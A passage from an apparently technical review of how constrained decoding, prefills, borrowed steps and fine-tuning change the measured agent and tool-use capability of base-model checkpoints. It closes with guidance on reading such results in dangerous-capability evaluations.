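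Whenever the model breaks the rules, the monitor uses them to work out a new prefill. It needs no access to token probabilities, so it also works with models behind an API. Generation stops at the "[Observation]" label, which prevents the model from inventing tool results. Crouse and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 70B but didn't specify whether it was the base or chat version. They ran every agent inside their framework, so their results don't show how much the enforcement helped.

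*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) makes that kind of comparison, but with the post-trained Qwen3-8B. Its system, AGENT-C, enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions. One version applies the rules during generation and backtracks when it detects a violation, while the other prompts the model again. Constrained generation scored 42.1% on retail tasks and 39.3% on airline tasks, compared with 36.5% and 36.7% for reprompting. Both versions always followed the rules. On the airline tasks, constrained generation also used 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens, so in a long task it may reduce the tokens used on failed attempts.

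*ORDER* (2026) uses small fine-tuned models to write behavior trees, which are plans in XML that a robot's software can run. Forcing only the opening of the plan stopped the models from beginning with prose and left the rest unconstrained. Enforcing the full grammar at every step made the plans worse, in that they compiled but didn't do what they were supposed to do.

*ORDER* blames the mask for pushing the models toward legal tokens that were inconsistent with the intended plan. But a model fine-tuned on valid plans should already put most of its probability on legal tokens, so the grammar may have differed from the training examples in some detail such as spacing. A base model has no such training, so the mask could help or hurt it. A direct test would rerun the JSON condition of ASAP with a grammar and the same prompts, and record the shares of readable turns and fixed issues.

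### How much do the borrowed steps help?

The three borrowed steps in ASAP show the model the format, but they may also help it solve the task. They come from a capable model working on the same bug, so they can reveal how the project is organized or open relevant files, and finding those files is part of fixing the bug. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps didn't contain the solution, and they stopped at three because some longer excerpts included parts of the correct patch.

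They measured the effect of the steps on the same 100 tasks:

| Borrowed steps | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| 1 | 27.7% | 32.0% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 42.0% |

Both models earned most of their points without any borrowed steps. The three steps added 9 of Qwen's 33 points and 14 of MiMo's 42.

Qin and colleagues compare ASAP's borrowed steps to the worked examples that evaluators normally give base models. In the earlier *APTBench*, they put three examples in most prompts so that they could extract the answers reliably. But those examples were for a static test, while ASAP's borrowed steps are part of the task the model has to solve.

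The second and third steps together added more than the first for both models. For MiMo, they added 10 points, compared with 4 for the first. The first step already shows a complete round, so it should help most if the steps only taught the format. This suggests that the later steps supply useful information about the bug, although base models may also need to see a pattern several times before they follow it reliably.

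A second set of borrowed steps, written by GLM-5.3-Flash, changed the scores by at most 3 points, so the results don't depend much on which model wrote the steps. But both sets came from capable models working on the same tasks, so both could have revealed something about the bug as well as taught the format. Borrowing three steps from a different task would separate these effects, because those steps would teach only the format.

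The comparison also covers only the two strongest base models. A weaker model, such as Gemma 4 26B-A4B, might get most of its score from the borrowed steps, or might be unable to use them.

### Why the two studies' scores aren't comparable

Both studies report how often base models fix software issues, but they measure different things. The bridge test starts much later in the task than ASAP and gives the model fewer steps:

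| | Bridge test | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the base model takes over | Just before the step that fixed the bug | After the first three steps |
| Steps allowed | 3 | 30 |
| How an action begins | The harness prefills its opening | The model reasons first, then opens a tag |
| Token limit per step | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Help after a mistake | None | One hint for each of two failure types |

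A high score on the bridge test means a model can finish a repair another model has prepared. In ASAP, the model must do most of the searching, editing and testing itself.

The test that started from the task alone looks closer to ASAP without borrowed steps. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base scored 20.2% in that test and 24.0% in ASAP. The similarity could be a coincidence, because ASAP used its own format, its hints and a sample of 100 tasks. For the post-trained version of the same model, Yu and colleagues list a score of 69.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while Qin and colleagues measured 49.4%. If different settings can produce a 20-point gap between those scores, the 4-point gap between the base scores means little.

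Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base is also the only model that both studies ran from the start of a task, and it needed the least help. Qin and colleagues didn't test the five checkpoints that scored zero, so it is still unknown whether a more natural format and a few borrowed steps would get them working.

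## Does constraining the format distort what a checkpoint is measured to be capable of?

A grammar can make a checkpoint look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on the attempts that would have broken the format without the grammar.

If the harness can parse a share *v* of a model's unconstrained attempts, and a share *s* of those succeed, the model's unconstrained score is *v* × *s*. For example, a model that writes a parseable call 20% of the time and gets 60% of those calls right scores 12%.

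It's tempting to assume that a grammar raises *v* to 100% and so reveals the 60%. But *s* describes only the attempts in which the model managed the format unaided, and those may have been the easier ones. The grammar adds the other 80% of attempts, which have their own success rate, *r*:

constrained score = *v* × *s* + (1 − *v*) × *r*

This holds if the prompt stays the same and the grammar accepts exactly what the harness can read. Masking never makes a valid output less likely, so the constrained score includes the original 12%, and *r* is the share of the added probability that goes to correct calls. The constrained score is 20% if *r* is 10% and 76% if *r* is 80%. It equals *s* only if *r* equals *s*.

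In the earlier example of tools A and B, the model wrote a valid call 42% of the time without a mask. If B was the right tool, 86% of those valid calls were correct, but only 40% of calls were correct with a mask, because *r* was 7%. If A was the right tool, 14% of the valid calls were correct without a mask and 60% of calls were correct with one, because *r* was 93%. The same grammar on the same model can therefore give a score far below or far above *s*.

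### Too low or too high

A constrained score will be too low if the mask pushes the model into text it can't continue well. That happened to Schall and de Melo's base models, which scored 41 points lower on average under a grammar when the prompt showed plain-text answers instead of JSON.

If a model scores lower with constrained decoding than without it, either the prompt has changed or the grammar is blocking outputs that the scorer would have accepted. Commonly, the format keeps the model from writing out its reasoning, as when GPT-4o mini had to answer Fan's mathematics problems through a function call.

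The choice of format can also lower scores by more than the grammar recovers. Grammar engines support JSON well, but in ASAP, a method for running base models through whole agent tasks, the models did far worse in JSON than in Markdown with XML tags, even without a grammar.

Constrained decoding can overstate a checkpoint's capability because it forces the model to output valid calls, some of which will be correct by chance. If a harness lists ten tools and forces a call, a model that chooses at random will pick the right one 10% of the time. Without the grammar, the same model might never produce a parseable call and so score zero.

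Repeated sampling makes this worse, since a guessing model with a 10% chance per attempt has a pass@8 of 57% and a pass@32 of 97%. Luck matters much less in long tasks, because the chance of guessing three choices correctly in a row is only 0.1%. Guidelines from METR (2024), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, nevertheless treat some success on very hard tasks as a possible sign of lucky guessing. They also flag erratic scores, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated runs of a task worth 10 points.

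The probability of choosing the right tool by chance depends on how the tool names are split into tokens, so it isn't always one divided by the number of tools. Suppose the tools are `search`, `get_weather` and `get_time`, and a random sampler picks evenly between the tokens `search` and `get_`. It will call `search` half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A model may also favor one tool whatever the user asks. An evaluator can measure how often this bias or luck produces a correct call by giving the model the same tools and grammar with a request from a different task, then scoring its calls against the original task.

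### Learning the interface or learning the task

The distinction between *v* and *s* matters most when an evaluator follows one model through training. Qin and colleagues did this with ASAP on nine checkpoints from five stages of one training run. The share of readable turns rose in the second stage, and the share of fixed issues rose in the third. Their finer measurements show what improved in each of these two stages.

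The share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% at the end of stage 1 to 97.06% at the end of stage 2. Yet the stage 2 model produced an applicable patch in only 36.33% of runs and solved the task in 10.15%. By the end of stage 3, those figures were 63.88% and 27.30%. Among runs with an applicable patch, the share that solved the task rose from about 28% to 43%, so the patches were better as well as more frequent.

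The cause of the stage 3 jump is less clear, because that stage both added recorded agent runs to the training data and extended the context length from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. The stage 2 model had to work beyond the length it was trained on, which could have hurt it in long tasks regardless of its skill. The agent data may also have taught the stage 3 model how such transcripts usually continue, a kind of familiarity with the format that a count of valid calls would not measure.

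Over the last third of stage 3, the average score on Qin and colleagues' usual general benchmarks rose by only 0.09 points, while the ASAP score rose by 4.35. The share of solved tasks then rose only slightly, to 29.95% after stage 4 and 30.65% after stage 5.

ASAP doesn't end a run at the first invalid call. A stricter harness might, and it would have shown a very different curve. Suppose a task takes 20 calls, each with the same independent chance of being valid, and one invalid call ends the run. Suppose also that the model would solve 30% of tasks if every call were valid, both before and after stage 2:

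| | End of stage 1 | End of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls | 79.78% | 97.06% |
| Runs with 20 valid calls in a row | 1.1% | 55% |
| Score if the model can solve 30% of tasks | 0.3% | 16.5% |
| Tasks solved out of 500 | About 2 | About 83 |

In this example, the model gets no better at the task itself, but its score rises fiftyfold. On a graph of the training run, this would look like a sudden gain in capability. With a grammar that kept every call valid without affecting the model's choices, the score would have been 30% at both points.

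Real errors probably cluster, which would reduce the effect. If a fifth of the runs had only invalid calls and the rest had none, average validity would still be about 80%, but 80% of runs would finish. An evaluator can check for clustering by recording where in each run the invalid calls occur.

### Tests that avoid writing calls

Another way to separate knowledge from format is to test the model without asking it to write tool calls. *APTBench*, by Qin and colleagues, does this with 5,982 questions based on recorded work in software engineering and web research. In a typical question, the model reads the first part of a run and chooses the best plan for the next step from several options.

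Scores on some questions still depend on format. The model must write the next shell command, and only an exact match counts, so a different command that does the same job is marked wrong. GLM-4.5 scored 0% on one set of 241 such questions, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. Qin and colleagues don't explain the zero, but a formatting or parsing problem seems likely. The zero lowers GLM-4.5's software average to 40.3%, below the smaller model's 41.9%. Without that set, GLM-4.5 would lead 46.0% to 44.0%.

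Multiple-choice questions have their own problems. Yu and colleagues, who were building a competing test at NVIDIA, audited 1,682 of the software questions, mostly by automated review. They judged 727 of them (43%) invalid because the official answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. In one question, options A and C had identical wording, but only A counted as correct.

In the worst set, which covered handling errors during software installation, 133 of 147 questions failed the audit. Even so, base models' scores on that set had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the scores of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. For another *APTBench* measure, the word overlap between a model's short Chinese answers to research questions and the reference answers, the correlation was 0.988. Neither score makes sense as a measure of software repair. Generally stronger models tend to do better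 on many tests, so a high correlation across ten models is weak evidence that a test measures a particular skill.

The same caution applies to the three tests that Yu and colleagues built as an alternative. They took successful runs by stronger post-trained models and found the first step at which the project's tests passed, which they call the decisive step. They then tested base models at that point in three ways:

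- **Decisive-Action BPB** (bits per byte) measures how probable the model finds the recorded action. It adds up −log₂ of the probability of each token and divides by the action's length in bytes, so that models with different tokenizers are comparable. Lower is better.
- **Patch MCQ** asks the model to choose between the recorded action and three alternatives that failed the project's tests.
- **Prefix-conditioned pass@K** lets the model take over at the decisive step and counts a success if any of *K* attempts passes the tests.

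The third is the bridge test described earlier, so the model does have to write calls, with some help from a prefill. The table gives rank correlations between ten base models' scores and their results after post-training. Yu and colleagues built the versions of their tests used here from DeepSWE, a separate coding benchmark.

| Measure on the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
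|---|---|---|
| Decisive-Action BPB | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Patch MCQ | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| Prefix-conditioned pass@32 | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| *APTBench*, software average | 0.879 | Not reported |
| RepoBench, code completion | 0.830 | 0.505 |

With ten models and no error estimates, the differences between the top rows may not mean much. The post-trained versions also come from different laboratories with different training methods.

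### Leaving format out of a likelihood score

The format of an action can lower its likelihood score even though the model generates no text. If the recorded action is a JSON tool call, a base model may assign low probability to the brackets and field names, which lowers the score even if the model predicts the repair well.

Yu and colleagues therefore scored only the explanatory text, the tool's name and its arguments, and left out the labels, braces and field names around them. They call this masking, although no tokens are blocked and the model still reads the formatting.

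This improved the rank correlation on all three sets of runs. The improvement was largest for SWE-bench Verified, where the decisive step often comes early. Yu and colleagues think the context contained too few earlier calls by then for the model to predict the format. So unfamiliar notation can distort a comparison of base models even when no harness has to parse anything.

Patch MCQ, by contrast, uses something like a token mask. It takes the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, ignores every other token and rescales those four to add up to one, so a model that guesses scores 25%. When models could reason for up to 1,000 tokens before answering, the weakest scored 28.7% on the DeepSWE questions and the strongest 50.8%. The 28.7% could look like modest skill to a reader who doesn't know the 25% baseline.

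Yu and colleagues also balanced the DeepSWE options so that always picking the longest one would score exactly 25%, no better than chance. They showed each question four times with the options in different positions, because models tend to favor certain letters. Using only one order lowered the average score by 3.9 points and swapped the top two models.

The pass@K results help explain the zeros in the earlier end-to-end test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base fixed nothing when it started from the task alone, but when it took over at the decisive step, it solved 84% of 98 SWE-bench Verified tasks at least once in 32 attempts. It had plenty of help, but the result shows that it could write a working fix despite its earlier score of zero.

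These tests are better at ranking checkpoints than at establishing what a checkpoint can do. An evaluator can't tell from a score of 0.1 bits per byte whether a model could break into a network. The tests also require a successful run to start from, which may not exist if no available model can do the task.

### Fine-tuning as a second opinion

Light fine-tuning teaches a model the format without blocking any tokens, so it can be used to check whether the grammar distorts measured capability. METR asks evaluators to do at least basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and general agency before they judge what a model can do. This is part of elicitation, which means bringing out abilities that a model has but doesn't show by default.

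METR divides the remaining failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures, such as failure to follow simple formatting, have an easy fix that works across tasks. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others.

An evaluator should correct every spurious failure by repairing the problem (for example, with a grammar) and rerunning the task, by patching the individual error and continuing, or by counting the run as a success. Counting the run as a success is much more generous, since a garbled call may also have been the wrong call. METR describes these categories as reasoned guesses that it hasn't tested experimentally.

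In the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, Qin and colleagues' four base models kept the same order as in ASAP. The chance of that happening at random is 1 in 24. Their success rates over several attempts also show how fine-tuning compares with extra sampling:

| Model | Before fine-tuning, pass@8 | After fine-tuning, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.2% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 23.0% | 31.6% |
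| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.6% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 56.2% | 53.2% |

The two weaker models solved more tasks in three attempts after fine-tuning than in eight attempts before it, so extra sampling did not substitute for fine-tuning on these models.

*Train-before-test* is a proposal to fine-tune all models on the same task data before comparing them, so that none benefits from having seen more of that kind of task in pretraining. However, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that different reasoning datasets can give the same base model substantially different scores, so a score from fine-tuning on only one may reflect the dataset rather than the model.

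Fine-tuning can also give early warning of a capability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, aiming to predict from checkpoints that still failed a task when later ones would succeed given a few examples in the prompt. If this works for hazardous tasks, fine-tuning a checkpoint could reveal a capability before grammar-constrained decoding or a better prompt does.

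### A test that separates the causes

The studies described so far each compare only some of the ways to obtain a tool call. Running five of them on the same checkpoints would show where the score comes from:

| Condition | What the model or harness does | What the condition helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | The model states its next action in its own words | Whether it knows what to do |
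| Format-requesting prompt | The prompt describes the format and gives examples | How much the format costs when nothing enforces it |
| Prefill | The harness writes the opening of the call | Whether the model's main difficulty is starting a call |
| Full grammar | The mask blocks every illegal token | The effect of removing all other format errors |
| Light fine-tuning | The model learns the format from harmless examples | Whether a learned format works better than an enforced one |

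The prompt should be identical in the second, third and fourth conditions. Each condition should use the same tasks, sampling settings and token limits, and should let the model reason before the call. Some tasks should have no suitable tool, and the grammar should let the model decline to call one.

The free-form condition needs fixed scoring rules or human graders, since a language model might correct mistakes in the answers it scores. Free-form answers also can't be used to run a multi-step task, because the harness needs a command to execute. The evaluator could test all five conditions on single decisions taken from recorded runs, then run whole tasks in the four that aren't free-form.

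For each condition with a required format, the evaluator should report four figures:

1. **Validity:** the share of attempts that the harness can read.
2. **Accuracy:** the share of all attempts that are both readable and correct.
3. **Wrong-but-valid rate:** the share that are readable but wrong.
4. **Random baseline:** the accuracy of a sampler that picks at random from what the mask allows.

Reporting validity and accuracy separately matters because a grammar can make every output valid while most remain wrong, as Ray found with small models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government-backed institutes), similarly recommends measuring the parts of a skill separately. Agent tests are outside its main scope, but it says many of its practices apply to them.

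These figures also give *r*, the success rate among the attempts that the grammar made valid. It equals the accuracy with the full grammar minus the accuracy with the format-requesting prompt, divided by the share of attempts that were invalid without the grammar. In the opening example, the model's output was correct in 12% of attempts and invalid in 80%. If the grammar raises accuracy to 20%, *r* is 10%. Random guessing among ten tools would give the same rate, so the grammar has added only guesses. If accuracy rises to 45%, *r* is about 41%, so the model must have been selecting the right tool far more often than chance.

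### Reading the results for a hazardous capability

In a test for a hazardous capability, the result should reflect what someone could get the model to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the target as the score that is likely within reach of a motivated bad actor, including through fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation. The main patterns would then have these meanings:

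| Pattern | Likely explanation | Meaning for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Low with a format request, well above chance with a grammar | Format failures hid the capability | Treat the capability as present at this checkpoint |
| Low with a format request, close to chance with a grammar | The grammar produced lucky guesses | The gain isn't evidence of capability |
| Prefill and grammar about equally high | The model mainly needed help to start a call | A very simple harness is enough to use the capability |
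| High in free form, low with a grammar | The format or mask disrupts the model | Don't use the constrained score as an upper limit |
| Low until fine-tuning, then high | Fine-tuning revealed or taught the capability | Treat it as within reach of anyone who can fine-tune the model |
| Close to chance in every condition | The model probably lacks the capability | Some reassurance, limited to the methods tried |

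The fine-tuning row is the hardest to interpret, because fine-tuning may teach the model new skills as well as the format. Using examples from unrelated, harmless tasks would help. If a model learns to call a calendar and a weather service and then does much better at attacking a test network, the training is unlikely to have taught it about networks. For an open model, whether fine-tuning taught the skill may not affect the decision, because an attacker could do the same fine-tuning. It matters more to a developer who wants to know when in pretraining the capability appeared.

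A valid but wrong call can also have consequences. On a practice problem, a failed attempt does little harm, so pass@k is a reasonable measure of what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly. Against a real network, a wrong command might raise an alarm or lock an account, so a model that succeeds once in 32 attempts may be much less useful to the attacker. The evaluator should choose *k* to match the number of attempts the target would allow.

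Even the last row can't rule out a capability, because there is usually some further way to improve a model's performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves open how much elicitation effort is enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns of the opposite risk, that elicitation can overfit to the test. An evaluator who tries many grammars and prompts should therefore choose among them using a separate set of tasks.

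The best condition to report depends on the decision. To judge the risk from a single checkpoint, METR advises using whichever version of the model and harness performs best. In a test with a grammar, that should mean the highest score that clearly beats the random baseline for its own condition. To find out when a capability appeared, the evaluator also needs to keep one condition the same across all checkpoints, because switching from free text to a grammar partway through the series could itself cause a jump in scores.
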